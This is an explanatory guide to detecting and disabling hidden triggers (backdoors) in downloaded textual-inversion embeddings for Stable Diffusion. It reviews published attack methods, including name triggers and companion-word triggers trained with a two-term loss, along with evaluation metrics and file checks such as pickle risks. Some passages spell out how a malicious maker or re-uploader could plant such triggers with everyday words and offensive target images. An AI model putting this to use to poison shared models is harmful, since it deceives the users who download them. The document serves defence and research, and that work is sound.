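# Finding and disabling hidden triggers in downloaded textual-inversion embeddings

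## What a downloaded embedding is and how a trigger is hidden in it

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by the prompt. Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of such models that anyone can download and run on a home computer. A model can draw towers and cats in general, but it has no word for one family's cat, or for a building missing from its training images. Textual inversion adds the missing word with little computation. It produces a small file that most users call an embedding, and its maker can share the file with others who run the same model.

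The maker can also train the embedding on a second set of pictures to add a behavior that the download page does not mention. The embedding then produces its advertised subject, the theme, under most prompts, but an unrelated target image when the prompt contains a certain word, the trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor or a trojan. Anyone who downloads an embedding therefore needs to find out whether it hides a trigger and, if so, whether a repair can disable the trigger without ruining the theme.

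There is little research on hiding triggers in embeddings. Two lines of work describe how to do it, and they share authors. Most of the testing comes from a group that hid triggers to stop people from abusing the theme and wanted those triggers to survive tampering, so its survival figures deserve slightly more scrutiny.

### From a prompt to an image

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed dictionary. Each number points to a table entry containing the token's word vector, which is a list of 768, 1,024 or 1,280 numbers, depending on the model. Context doesn't affect the word vectors at this stage, so "cat" has the same one in every prompt.

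The text encoder, a neural network, adds context by turning the whole sequence of word vectors into a new sequence in which the numbers at each position also depend on other words. The word "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank robber" when it enters the encoder, but a different one in each when it comes out. Stable Diffusion's encoders follow the design of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, in which the output at each position depends only on the words up to that point. But the sequence always ends with positions that come after every word, so part of the output reflects the whole prompt, whatever the word order. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), who introduced textual inversion in *An Image is Worth One Word*, call the encoder's output for a prompt $y$ the conditioning code and write it $c_\theta(y)$.

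The conditioning code reaches the picture through cross-attention. At several layers of the denoising network, every region of the half-finished picture yields a query vector, and every position of the conditioning code yields a key vector and a value vector. The better a region's query matches a position's key, the more of that position's value flows into the region:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

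Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the matrices of queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. A region where a cat is forming typically gives a large attention weight to the position of "cat" in the prompt. The network then estimates the remaining noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder converts the final latent into pixels.

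One entry in the word table can influence every region of the image at every step, and its effect depends on the words around it. This dependence on context is a normal part of language, and it is enough to make a hidden trigger possible.

### How textual inversion learns a new word

The maker invents a word that no dictionary contains, the placeholder, usually written S*, and gives it a new entry in the table. The entry starts as a copy of the vector of some rough description, "cat" for a particular cat, "sculpture" for a particular sculpture. The maker then collects three to five pictures of the theme in different poses or settings, freezes every weight of the text encoder and the denoising network, and adjusts the new vector $v$ until the frozen model reproduces the pictures. Gal and colleagues look for the vector with the smallest average error $L(v)$:

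$$L(v)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y))-\epsilon\big\rVert^2,\qquad v_*=\arg\min_v L(v)$$

In the formula, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random draws. Each draw takes one of the theme pictures $x$, compresses it to its latent $z$, and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, with the time step $t$ setting the amount of noise. It also picks a bland sentence $y$ that contains the placeholder, such as "A photo of S*" or "A rendition of S*". The network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise from $z_t$ and the sentence, and the loss is the squared distance between this estimate and the actual noise. A good estimate requires information about the picture under the noise. The sentence has none outside the placeholder, so training has to put that information into $v$.

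In the original experiments this took 5,000 steps with four images per step on two data-centre graphics cards. The base model, meaning the diffusion model and text encoder that the embedding is added to, was a latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters and a BERT-type text encoder. Gal and colleagues also paid annotators to describe the same objects in up to 30 words. The descriptions tended to miss finer features that the single learned vector reproduced, such as the colour pattern of a teapot.

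This procedure never changes the model's weights, so a prompt without the placeholder runs exactly as it did before the embedding was added. But the loss is computed only on the sentences and pictures that the maker supplies, so it doesn't constrain what $v$ does in other sentences. The maker can also pair different sentences with different pictures.

### Sharing, size and fit

People share embeddings on public websites. *THEMIS*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues about triggers in embeddings, describes Civitai as the preferred place for makers of AI images to share their work. It reports that the site has about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million active users a month. These figures are undated and cover the whole site, not just embeddings.

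Embeddings are appealing partly because they are small. An embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes around 30 KB, against more than 5 GB for a model personalised with DreamBooth, a rival method that retrains the model's own weights. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives a size of 8 KB for a single word vector of 1,280 numbers. An embedding may contain several vectors, which sit side by side in the prompt as if the placeholder were several words. At four bytes per number, a 768-number vector needs about 3 KB, so a 30 KB file has room for roughly ten.

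Each embedding fits one family of base models. One reason is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 has word vectors of 768 numbers and Stable Diffusion 2.1 has vectors of 1,024, so a file for one cannot go into the table of the other. The other reason is that training tuned $v$ against a particular encoder and denoising network. Even if the lengths matched, with a different encoder the same numbers would represent something else or nothing. Download pages therefore state the base model, and the maker of a trojaned embedding can predict fairly well what software the victim will run.

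An embedding, including any trigger hidden in it, generally keeps working on other models in the same family. Gal and colleagues report on their project page that learned words also work with downstream models such as Blended Latent Diffusion, an image-editing method. Wu and colleagues tested a trojaned embedding on a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that they had retrained on explicit images with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of extra weights to a model. Raters judged that 96% of the images from prompts containing the trigger did not match the prompt, against 1% for an ordinary embedding. The researchers attribute this to the text encoder, which the retraining barely changed. They report a similar result, 98% against 3%, on Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 retrained on images from the commercial service Midjourney. It is unclear from the paper whether that embedding was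 trained on plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 or on Openjourney itself, so the LoRA test is the better evidence. Switching to a popular model derived from the same base therefore looks like a poor way to disable a trigger. Neither test covered a base model newer than the Stable Diffusion 2 series.

### When the name is the trigger

The simplest trojan needs no change to the training method. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (AAAI 2024), Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues ran ordinary textual inversion with pictures that didn't match the name. They chose a name that describes one thing and trained its embedding on four to six photographs of another. In their main example, they trained the name "beautiful car" on pictures of a Chow Chow, so a prompt for a beautiful car on a road produces a dog on a road.

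This works with everyday words because the tokenizer treats the pair as one new dictionary entry. "Beautiful" and "car" keep their old word vectors, and the pair has its own vector, unrelated to theirs. The sample images for prompts with "beautiful", "car" or "dog" alone were normal.

The researchers compared several kinds of name, and the differences are useful to anyone who wants to provoke such a trigger:

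- A single invented word, "[V]", trained on pictures of a certain drinks can, brought up the can when used alone. Combined with another noun it gave itself away: "[V] car" produced cars with the texture of the can.
- An invented word plus an ordinary one, "[V] dog", also brought up the can. Half of the name did nothing: a prompt for "[V] can" did not produce the target.
- Two ordinary words, as in "beautiful car", worked too, and Huang and colleagues consider this the stealthiest choice, since the prompt contains no odd characters.

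Their success rates, however, come from the names "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", while the "beautiful car" case rests on sample pictures. For each name and each of five wrong subjects (a backpack, a bowl, a can, a clock and a dog), they generated 100 images and used CLIP to classify each one as closer to the advertised class or to the wrong subject. The attack success rate, meaning the share of images classified as the wrong subject, was between 99% and 100% in all ten combinations. They do not name the version of Stable Diffusion they used. Training took 2,000 steps, and all the experiments ran on one 32 GB graphics card.

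A second experiment is more informative about what this kind of trojan can and cannot hide. The researchers kept the training set at six pictures but replaced some of the dog pictures with honest pictures of the advertised class:

| Dog pictures out of six | Wrong subject for "[V] car" | Wrong subject for "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% |
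| 5 | 98% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The trojan almost disappears when the training set contains only one or two wrong pictures, and it triggers erratically with three or four. It is reliable only when all or nearly all of the pictures are wrong, but then the embedding no longer produces its theme. Anyone who uses the embedding deliberately will notice this within a picture or two. The danger is that someone will type its name by accident. If a program loads a whole folder of embeddings at once, a file named after a common phrase could sit there for months before a prompt happens to contain that phrase.

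Textual inversion leaves the rest of the model intact, so testing the base model on unrelated prompts will not reveal a poisoned embedding. Huang and colleagues generated 100 images for each of seven ordinary classes with each of ten poisoned models, using prompts without the trigger. On average, CLIP recognised the right class in 99% to 100% of the images, about the same as for the clean model. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images also stayed near its clean value. When the researchers planted the same triggers with DreamBooth instead, average recognition fell to between 6% and 54%.

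The researchers tested no defences and conclude that further research is needed. They think a user without access to the model has hardly any chance of defending themselves, since nobody can try every word. They expect that a user with access could in principle test the newly added dictionary entries, but the victim does not know which of tens of thousands of entries are new. However, their victim downloads a complete poisoned model with the extra entry already inside. Someone who downloads a separate embedding is much better off, because the file itself is the new entry and they have only one name to test instead of the whole dictionary.

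### When a companion word is the trigger

A trojan that leaves the theme working is harder to notice. Wu and colleagues bind a target image to the placeholder, S*, combined with an ordinary word or phrase. In their example, the theme is the Eiffel Tower and the added phrase is "on fire". The prompt "An art work of S*" produces the tower in some artistic style, but "A photo of S* on fire" produces a red teapot. "On fire" without the placeholder still produces flames, since the base model has not changed.

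To get there they add a second term to the loss of textual inversion. Write $y(v)$ for a neutral sentence with the placeholder, $y_i^{tr}$ for the $i$-th trigger, $x_i$ for the target image that belongs to it, and $\oplus$ for putting the trigger into the sentence. With $N$ triggers the maker solves

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{E}(x)}\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y(v)))\big\rVert_2^2}_{\text{theme}}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{E}(x_i)}\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y(v)\oplus y_i^{tr}))\big\rVert_2^2}_{\text{trigger } i}$$

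The theme term is the original loss, which is small when "a photo of S*" produces the tower. Each trigger term is the same loss on different data, and is small when "a photo of S* on fire" produces the teapot. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the trigger terms. A single vector $v$ can make both kinds of term small because the frozen encoder turns the two prompts into different conditioning codes. Training searches for a vector whose interaction with "fire" inside the encoder produces a code for a teapot. Wu and colleagues do not analyze that interaction, so this last step is inferred from the architecture rather than measured.

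Computing every trigger term at every step is slow. With ten triggers, training took nearly 5.5 times as long as ordinary textual inversion. The published algorithm therefore takes a shortcut and rolls dice for each training sample:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it falls below $\beta$, take a theme picture and a neutral sentence, possibly scramble the sentence a little, and compute the theme loss.
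3. Otherwise pick one of the $N$ triggers at random, take its target image, put the trigger into the sentence, and compute that trigger's loss.
4. After a full batch, adjust $v$ and nothing else.

On average, this shortcut is equivalent to using the two-term loss with $\lambda=(1-\beta)/(\beta N)$, because the expected loss per sample is $\beta$ times the theme term plus $(1-\beta)/N$ times the sum of the trigger terms. At $\beta=0.5$, the value in the experiments, a single trigger has the same weight as the theme, and each of ten triggers has a tenth of that weight. The main runs on the original latent diffusion model lasted 10,000 steps, with ten samples per step. About 50,000 of those 100,000 samples went to the theme, and with ten triggers, each trigger would have received about 5,000.

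The shortcut makes the target image cruder, especially when $\beta$ is high. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers preferred a milder shortcut that keeps both terms but evaluates only a random portion of the triggers at each step.

They also varied $\beta$ with one trigger on the latent diffusion model. A larger share of theme samples made the theme much more faithful and the trigger only a little weaker. They conclude that an embedding picks up a trigger easily. A maker can therefore devote most of the training to making the theme look good and still keep a working trigger.

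The scrambling in step 2 is called prompt augmentation. With probability $\gamma$, which the researchers set to 0.1 for the latent diffusion model and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion, the algorithm drops or swaps tokens in the neutral sentence. This variety keeps the vector from fitting the exact wording of the few templates. But augmentation also reduces editability, the ability of the rest of the prompt to change the scene, because a vector that has to produce the theme under all kinds of scrambled sentences in effect overrides the sentence. Raising $\gamma$ gave images that matched the theme more faithfully but followed the prompt less closely.

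Using more varied sentences with the trigger did worse damage. The target image began to replace the theme, and arbitrary words could produce it. The algorithm therefore scrambles only the sentences without a trigger. Unrelated prompts will expose a trojan only if its maker skipped this precaution.

A maker who wants to cover a whole idea, such as fire, has to account for the many words that express it. Wu and colleagues group trigger words by the distance between their vectors, so that "burning" and "fiery" fall in the same group, and give each group its own target image. They tested the method on the original latent diffusion model and on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with five theme pictures and two pictures per target. Across four scenarios (false rumours, nudity, crime and shocking content), raters judged that between 95% and 100% of the images from triggered prompts failed to match the prompt.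 This share, called the protection success rate, counts any failure to match, whether or not the target image appears.

### How much fits into one vector

The word vector in the latent diffusion model has only 1,280 numbers, and the maker must use them to encode the look of the theme, the look of every target image and the rule for telling the cases apart. At some point, these start to interfere with one another.

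Wu and colleagues demonstrated this interference by training one embedding with three groups of trigger words, related to burning, rebellion and catastrophe, and three target images. Each group produced its own target, with protection success rates of 96%, 94% and 100%. But some targets merged. An alarm clock and an elephant statue came out in the shape of the red teapot that belonged to another group. Squared error causes this merging. If one output $u$ has to match two pictures $a$ and $b$, the sum $\lVert u-a\rVert^2+\lVert u-b\rVert^2$ is smallest at their average, $u=(a+b)/2$. When a vector has too little capacity to separate its targets, its output drifts towards their average, which looks like a blend.

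An embedding with more vectors has more room for triggers. In tests on the latent diffusion model only, the researchers varied the number of vectors from one to three and used up to eight trigger groups of 8 to 15 synonyms each, or as many as 120 words in total. Longer trigger lists lowered both the likeness to the theme and the fit between image and prompt, though embeddings with three vectors kept a better likeness than embeddings with one. The longer lists hardly affected the triggers, and the protection success rate stayed at about 94% or above throughout.

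A one-vector embedding that reproduces its theme crisply and follows prompts well probably does not carry dozens of triggers with recognisable targets, but it could easily carry one. Having several vectors does not make a file more suspicious, since honest makers also add vectors to get a better likeness.

The blending also matters more for hostile use than for protective use. Someone who only wants to spoil a forbidden picture can accept a clock shaped like a teapot, but an attacker who wants the victim to see one specific, recognisable image cannot. For that attacker, the practical limit on the number of triggers is probably lower than one would infer from the protection success rates. Wu and colleagues did not set out to measure that limit.

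### The same training, two purposes

The stated aim of *THEMIS* is to let people publish a theme without handing over a tool for abuse. Someone who shares an embedding of a real person may want it to work for portraits but fail when the prompt contains "naked". The downloader runs the base model at home and can pick a version without filters, so the protection has to be in the embedding itself. The maker therefore lists forbidden words, trains them into the embedding as triggers and publishes it. The researchers call this concept censorship and treat the downloader as the adversary.

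A malicious maker could use the same method without changes, because the formula places no condition on the trigger words or the target images. The maker could pick "birthday" instead of "on fire" and an obscene or defamatory picture instead of the teapot, and the training would run in the same way. It is an open question whether the method would succeed as often with such everyday words, since the experiments used words like "fire", "naked" and "prison". Very common words might be awkward triggers. A maker could hardly use "photo", for instance, because the neutral sentences that teach the theme contain it.

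The hidden trigger also doesn't have to come from the person who made the theme. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method trains from scratch and needs the theme pictures, and they would like a future version to let sharing sites add triggers to other people's uploads. Someone without the original pictures could use a clean embedding to generate as many as they need, and the slides for the conference talk, *Themis* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), already include generated images among the theme pictures. A stranger could plausibly download a popular embedding, retrain it with a trigger and upload it again under the old name, though the group did not try this.

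The downloader cannot tell from the file whether a trigger is meant as protection or as an attack. The file holds vectors and perhaps a name, but not the list of trigger words, the target images or the reason for choosing them. A maker who intends protection can describe the restriction on the download page, in which case it isn't hidden. Without such a note, a teapot in place of a burning tower would suggest protection, and an advertisement in place of a birthday party would suggest an attack, but the downloader would only be guessing from the images. Researchers built the triggers in the name-trigger paper and the *THEMIS* paper for their own experiments, and neither paper reports a trojaned embedding found on a sharing site.

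An unexpected picture can also come from the base model. In *PersGuard*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) put protective triggers into Stable Diffusion 2.1. They assume that a company receives a request to protect certain pictures and trains the restriction into the model before releasing it. If someone later personalises the model on those pictures with DreamBooth, the results carry a warning mark in the corner, show only the background, or contain a substitute for the protected object, such as a rabbit instead of a dog. Personalisation with other pictures removes the trigger and works normally.

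The company also trains the model in advance on the protected pictures, so that the user's own training changes little and the trigger survives it. In most of the tests, the company knows the pictures, the invented word and the prompt that the user will choose. Liu and colleagues concentrate on DreamBooth, so their results do not show how an embedding would behave in a model altered this way. The results are still a reason to run a suspicious prompt once with an ordinary noun in place of the placeholder before blaming the download.

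## Measuring whether a trigger fires and what a repair costs

Anyone who repairs a trojaned embedding has to check that the trigger no longer works and that the theme still does. Looking at a few pictures is enough in obvious cases, but the published tests use scores, at least one of which is easy to misread.

Most of the scores come from CLIP, which has an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$ that turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same dimension. A CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors, so a higher score means a closer match.

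### Fidelity and editability

The CLIP image score measures fidelity, the likeness between a generated image $\tilde{x}$ and a picture $x$ of the theme:

$$\text{CLIP}_{img}(\tilde{x},x)=\frac{f_I(\tilde{x})\cdot f_I(x)}{\lVert f_I(\tilde{x})\rVert\,\lVert f_I(x)\rVert}$$

Gal and colleagues generate 64 images from "A photo of S*" and average this score over every pairing of a generated image with a training image.

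The CLIP text score measures editability. It compares the generated image with the prompt $y$:

$$\text{CLIP}_{txt}(\tilde{x},y)=\frac{f_I(\tilde{x})\cdot f_T(y)}{\lVert f_I(\tilde{x})\rVert\,\lVert f_T(y)\rVert}$$

Here the researchers leave the placeholder S* out of $y$, so they compare pictures generated from "A photo of S* on the moon" with the text "A photo of on the moon". Their other test prompts change the style ("An oil painting of S*") or add a second subject ("Elmo holding a S*").

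Because the text score leaves out the placeholder, an embedding that does nothing can score well on it. For reference, Gal and colleagues scored two extremes. The first was the training pictures, treated as if the model had generated them, which gives a perfect likeness whatever the prompt. The second was images generated from prompts without the placeholder, which follow the text but contain no trace of the theme. A repair that wipes out the theme pushes an embedding towards the second extreme and may well raise its text score. A higher text score is therefore an improvement only if the image score has not dropped.

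Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP is less sensitive to shape than to meaning, so a repair could slightly distort the shape of the Eiffel Tower without changing the image score much. They also checked the scores against people's judgments, collecting 600 rankings for likeness to the theme and 600 for fit to the text, and found the same trade-off between the two.

Some papers add the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two whole sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features. If $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of those features for the real pictures, and $\tilde{m}$ and $\tilde{C}$ are the same for the generated ones, then

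$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-\tilde{m}\rVert_2^2+\text{Tr}\big(C+\tilde{C}-2(C\tilde{C})^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but FID values cannot be compared across papers. For the name trigger "beautiful car" without any defence, *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an FID of 37.97, using 3,000 captions from a dataset of faces. For the same trigger, *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.39 with short prompts and 22.66 with long ones. It also notes that harmless differences in lighting, composition or style can raise FID considerably, because a prompt as open as "a photo of a beautiful car" fits many different pictures.

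FID is of little use for judging a repaired embedding. If the captions do not contain the placeholder, changing the embedding file cannot change the FID score.

### The same scores with a trigger in the prompt

Wu and colleagues also calculate both CLIP scores on images from prompts that contain the trigger. The triggered image score, $\text{CLIP}^{tri}_{img}$, compares these images with the theme. The triggered text score, $\text{CLIP}^{tri}_{txt}$, compares them with the triggered prompt. If the trigger works, at least one of these scores should be low. Another score, $\text{CLIP}_{img\text{-}p}$, compares the same images with the target image and is the most direct sign that the trigger has fired.

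Their first test case is the Eiffel Tower embedding that produces a red teapot when the prompt mentions fire. The results cover Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD 2.1) and the original latent diffusion model (LDM):

| Score | Ordinary, SD 2.1 | Trojaned, SD 2.1 | Ordinary, LDM | Trojaned, LDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to theme, clean prompts | 0.8123 | 0.8131 | 0.6468 | 0.6240 |
| Fit to text, clean prompts | 0.2870 | 0.2798 | 0.2792 | 0.2694 |
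| Likeness to theme, triggered prompts | 0.9312 | 0.543 | 0.7753 | 0.5283 |
| Fit to text, triggered prompts | 0.2654 | 0.2305 | 0.2531 | 0.2059 |
| Likeness to target, triggered prompts | 0.5566 | 0.7109 | 0.4949 | 0.6929 |
| Protection success rate (PSR) | 25% | 98% | 3% | 99% |

On Stable Diffusion with clean prompts, the trojaned embedding scores 0.0008 higher than the ordinary one on fidelity and 0.0072 lower on the text score. Both differences are within the spread of about 0.01 that the paper gives for each score, so neither is meaningful. When the prompt mentions fire, the trojaned embedding's likeness to the theme is 0.543, against 0.9312 for the ordinary one. Its likeness to the target is 0.7109 against 0.5566, and its PSR is 98% against 25%.

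Testing with clean prompts doesn't reveal a trigger, because half of the training went into making the embedding behave normally on them. A downloader also has no ordinary embedding of the same theme for comparison, as the researchers did. Across the four scenarios on Stable Diffusion, ordinary embeddings score from 0.73 to 0.85 for fidelity on clean prompts, but the largest gap between an ordinary embedding and its trojaned counterpart is 0.054, so a file that scores 0.80 could be either.

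In the LDM results, fidelity on clean prompts falls by 0.02 to 0.04 in all four scenarios. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-censorship, meaning that the trigger also affects prompts it was not meant for. But the spread of these scores is between 0.08 and 0.19, so nobody could diagnose a trojan from a drop this small.

Images from the eight ordinary embeddings, which were not trained on the target, score between 0.49 and 0.56 for likeness to it, so a score of about 0.5 is normal for two unrelated pictures. Images from the trojaned embeddings score between 0.68 and 0.75. The two ranges don't overlap, but the scores are not percentages, and an image that scores 0.71 is not 71% like the target teapot.

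Oddly, the ordinary embedding also resembles its theme more closely with "on fire" in the prompt (0.9312) than without it (0.8123). The paper does not explain the difference, but the clean prompts may include sketches and other changes of style that lower the average. Whatever the reason, scores from before and after a repair are comparable only if they use the same prompts.

### Two versions of the same results

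Most of the LDM figures had already appeared in the 2023 preprint, where Wu and colleagues report using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 2025 version, published at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), attributes them to LDM. For the nudity and shocking-content scenarios, every CLIP score and PSR that appears in both versions is identical.

A few other figures changed while their spread stayed exactly the same. In the crime scenario, the fidelity of the ordinary embedding fell from 0.8010 to 0.7010 and that of the trojaned one from 0.7582 to 0.6782, which roughly halves the fidelity apparently lost to the trojan. It is unclear whether these changes are corrections or typing errors.

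The NDSS attribution is more plausible because the preprint's word vectors have 1,280 numbers, as in LDM, while those in the Stable Diffusion 1 series have 768. The LDM figures in the table above therefore follow the NDSS version. The conclusion about triggers is the same under either label, but the preprint's table can't be relied on as separate evidence that the method works on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

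### Counting the images that show the target

The attack success rate, or ASR, is simpler than a similarity score:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered images that show the target}}{\text{all triggered images}}$$

Huang and colleagues used CLIP to classify each image by subject. As they describe it, there was no option for "neither", so even a smeared, unrecognisable picture counts as either the advertised subject or the wrong one. This hardly matters when testing a working trojan, but it would matter after a repair that damages the images.

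In *PEPPER*, Chew and colleagues use both CLIP and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as judges. The two usually roughly agree, but in a test of the detector UFID on short prompts with "beautiful car", the ASR was 82% according to CLIP and 0% according to GPT-4o. Their summary counts this as a failure of the detector, which is correct only if CLIP is right.

*PEPPER* also compared the two judges with three human annotators on 200 images. The annotators' majority verdict matched CLIP on 99% of the images and GPT-4o on 98.5%. This is weak evidence that the judges can recognise a fired textual-inversion trigger, because all 200 images came from long prompts that *PEPPER*'s defence had already rewritten. Both judges put the ASR for these triggers at 0% in that setting, so the sample can have contained hardly any images in which one fired. The sample also left out the UFID test, in which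 the judges disagreed badly.

### Why a high protection success rate can mislead

PSR counts something else:

$$\text{PSR}=\frac{\text{triggered images that do not match the prompt}}{\text{all triggered images}}$$

Wu and colleagues illustrate PSR with eight images from the prompt "a photo of a naked S*". Five show the red teapot, two show a clothed person, and one shows a naked body. PSR is 7/8, or 87.5%, because only the image of the naked body matches the prompt. ASR would be 5/8, or 62.5%.

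Let $a$ be the share of images that show the target, $b$ the share that show what the prompt asked for, and $c$ the share that show anything else, with $a+b+c=1$. Then

$$\text{ASR}=a,\qquad \text{PSR}=a+c=1-b$$

Either $a$ or $c$ is acceptable when the goal is to block a forbidden picture, but removing a hidden trigger requires $a$ to be zero, and PSR does not give $a$. A low PSR after a repair is good evidence that it worked, because most images then show what the user asked for, but a high PSR could mean either that the trigger still fires or that the repair has damaged the embedding so badly that no prompt works.

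When Wu and colleagues added noise to a trojaned embedding, PSR dipped slightly and then rose again as the noise destroyed the theme. PSR stayed acceptable even when some synonyms of a trigger word did not produce the target properly. The researchers suspect that training had also damaged the embedding's ability to combine with words close to the trigger.

The clearest example is in the preprint, where Wu and colleagues used the theme itself as the target. PSR still came to 67%, even though the trigger had no different image to produce. The embedding had learned to produce its theme with or without the trigger word.

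Even an ordinary embedding has a PSR above zero. In the nudity scenario on Stable Diffusion, raters rejected 47% of the images from the ordinary embedding, because the base model often fails to draw what the prompt describes. It makes sense to compare a repaired file's PSR with that baseline.

The abbreviation PSR is also ambiguous. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, uses it for "preservation success rate", which measures how well a model keeps the rest of the prompt when the trigger is present. A high value indicates a more effective attack.

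### How reliable the human ratings are

For the PSR figures, Wu and colleagues recruited 100 people aged 21 to 30, 69 of them men. The raters answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image represents "a photo of * on fire". The researchers did not tell them the study was about protection, and mixed in harmless images to hide this. They built the prompts from sentence templates they had held out of training.

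This is a reasonable way to find out whether a picture matches a prompt, but a "no" doesn't show whether the rater saw a teapot, an intact tower or a mess. The raters' narrow age range may also affect their judgments, particularly about nudity or shocking content.

The paper measures agreement among the raters with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average proportion of agreement and $\bar{P}_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means everyone agrees, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a share $p$ of all answers is "no", then $\bar{P}_e=p^2+(1-p)^2$.

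For the Eiffel Tower on Stable Diffusion, the trojaned embedding has a kappa of 0.451. With $p=0.98$, that implies about 98% agreement between raters, compared with about 96% by chance. The ordinary embedding has a kappa of 0.3753, which with $p=0.25$ implies about 77% agreement, compared with 62.5% by chance. Raters disagreed fairly often about whether an ordinary picture of a burning tower matched its prompt, so the 25% baseline is less reliable than it looks.

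In the nudity scenario on LDM, the trojaned embedding has a PSR of 100% but a kappa of only 0.4788. A kappa below 1 means the raters disagreed about some images, so they can't all have answered "no" to every one. Either the 100% is rounded or it comes from a majority vote on each image.

Wu and colleagues regard a low kappa as favourable for a protected embedding, because they take it as a sign that the apparent failures are debatable. But for a user checking whether a trigger still fires, disagreement only makes the answer less certain.

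### When a repair has succeeded

Wu and colleagues count an attempt to defeat their protection as successful if it leaves normal use unaffected and lowers PSR by making the forbidden content appear. For a downloader who wants to remove a hidden trigger, the equivalent conditions are:

1. The target image no longer appears when the prompt contains the trigger.
2. Fidelity and editability hold up on clean prompts.

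It is best to check the first condition by looking at the images or measuring their likeness to the target. PSR alone won't do, because three of the four possible results of a triggered prompt push it up:

| What the triggered prompt produces | Likeness to target | Likeness to theme | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target image | High | Low | High |
| The theme, changed as the prompt asks | Low | High | Low |
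| The theme, with the trigger word ignored | Low | High | High |
| A ruined or unrelated picture | Low | Low | High |

In these tests, "low" likeness to the target means roughly 0.5, the level of an ordinary embedding. A downloader doesn't have the attacker's target image, but someone who has found the trigger can use it to generate a few pictures before the repair and keep those as the reference.

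An embedding that ignores the trigger word meets the first condition, because the hidden picture no longer appears, but it has lost some editability. Clean prompts may not reveal that loss, so it is also worth checking the text score on the prompt containing the trigger word.

The paper sets no numerical limit for the second condition. A fidelity loss of 0.03 would be unremarkable on LDM, where scores vary by several times that amount, but would more likely be real damage on Stable Diffusion, where the spread is often close to 0.01.

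## Checking an embedding before use

Checking an embedding starts with the file, moves on to the numbers inside it, and ends with generating test pictures. The later checks take longer but are more useful. Only test pictures give direct evidence of a companion-word trigger.

### The file

Checking an embedding starts with where the file came from. Someone could have added a trigger to a re-uploaded copy, so it is best to get the file from its original maker. If the site publishes a checksum, a short code that changes when anything in the file changes, the downloader can use it to confirm that a copy is identical to the original, though the original could itself contain a trigger.

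The name is also worth checking, because an embedding called "beautiful car" takes over that phrase whenever someone types it. Many programs take the placeholder from the file name, so renaming the file to something nobody would type by accident, such as "xq-tower-7", should stop a name trigger from firing unintentionally, but it won't stop a companion-word trigger.

The file contains a table with one row per word vector. Each row should have the length that the stated base model needs. A mismatch means the download page is wrong or the file is not the one described, but it isn't a sign of a trigger. The number of rows is worth writing down because it determines whether any vectors can be removed.

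The file format also matters because loading some formats can run code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions that Python follows when it loads the file, and these can run any command. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the developer's machine when loaded. The study lists torch.save, the usual way to save files in the PyTorch library, among the vulnerable methods. Embeddings ending in .pt or .bin are usually pickles. A safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading it doesn't run code from the file.

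Pickles are still common. In recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, *DITTO* (2026) counted 8,859 pickle files with a valid result from the site's scanner, which labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". These were pre-trained models in general, so the proportions may differ for embeddings. According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle as well, so the downloader has to choose the safetensors copy. If there is only a pickle, it is safer to open it in an isolated container, as *DITTO* did with PyTorch files, and save the numbers as safetensors from there.

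A "safe" result from a pickle scan doesn't rule out a trained trigger. The scan checks for malicious code that would attack the computer when the file loads, whereas a trigger is part of the embedding's numbers and only changes the generated pictures. Converting a trojaned embedding to safetensors therefore copies the trigger exactly.

### The length of the vectors

Once the file is open, its word vectors are easy to compare with those in the base model's dictionary. The two checks below look at vector length and nearest words, but no one seems to have published a test of this kind of inspection on trojaned embeddings.

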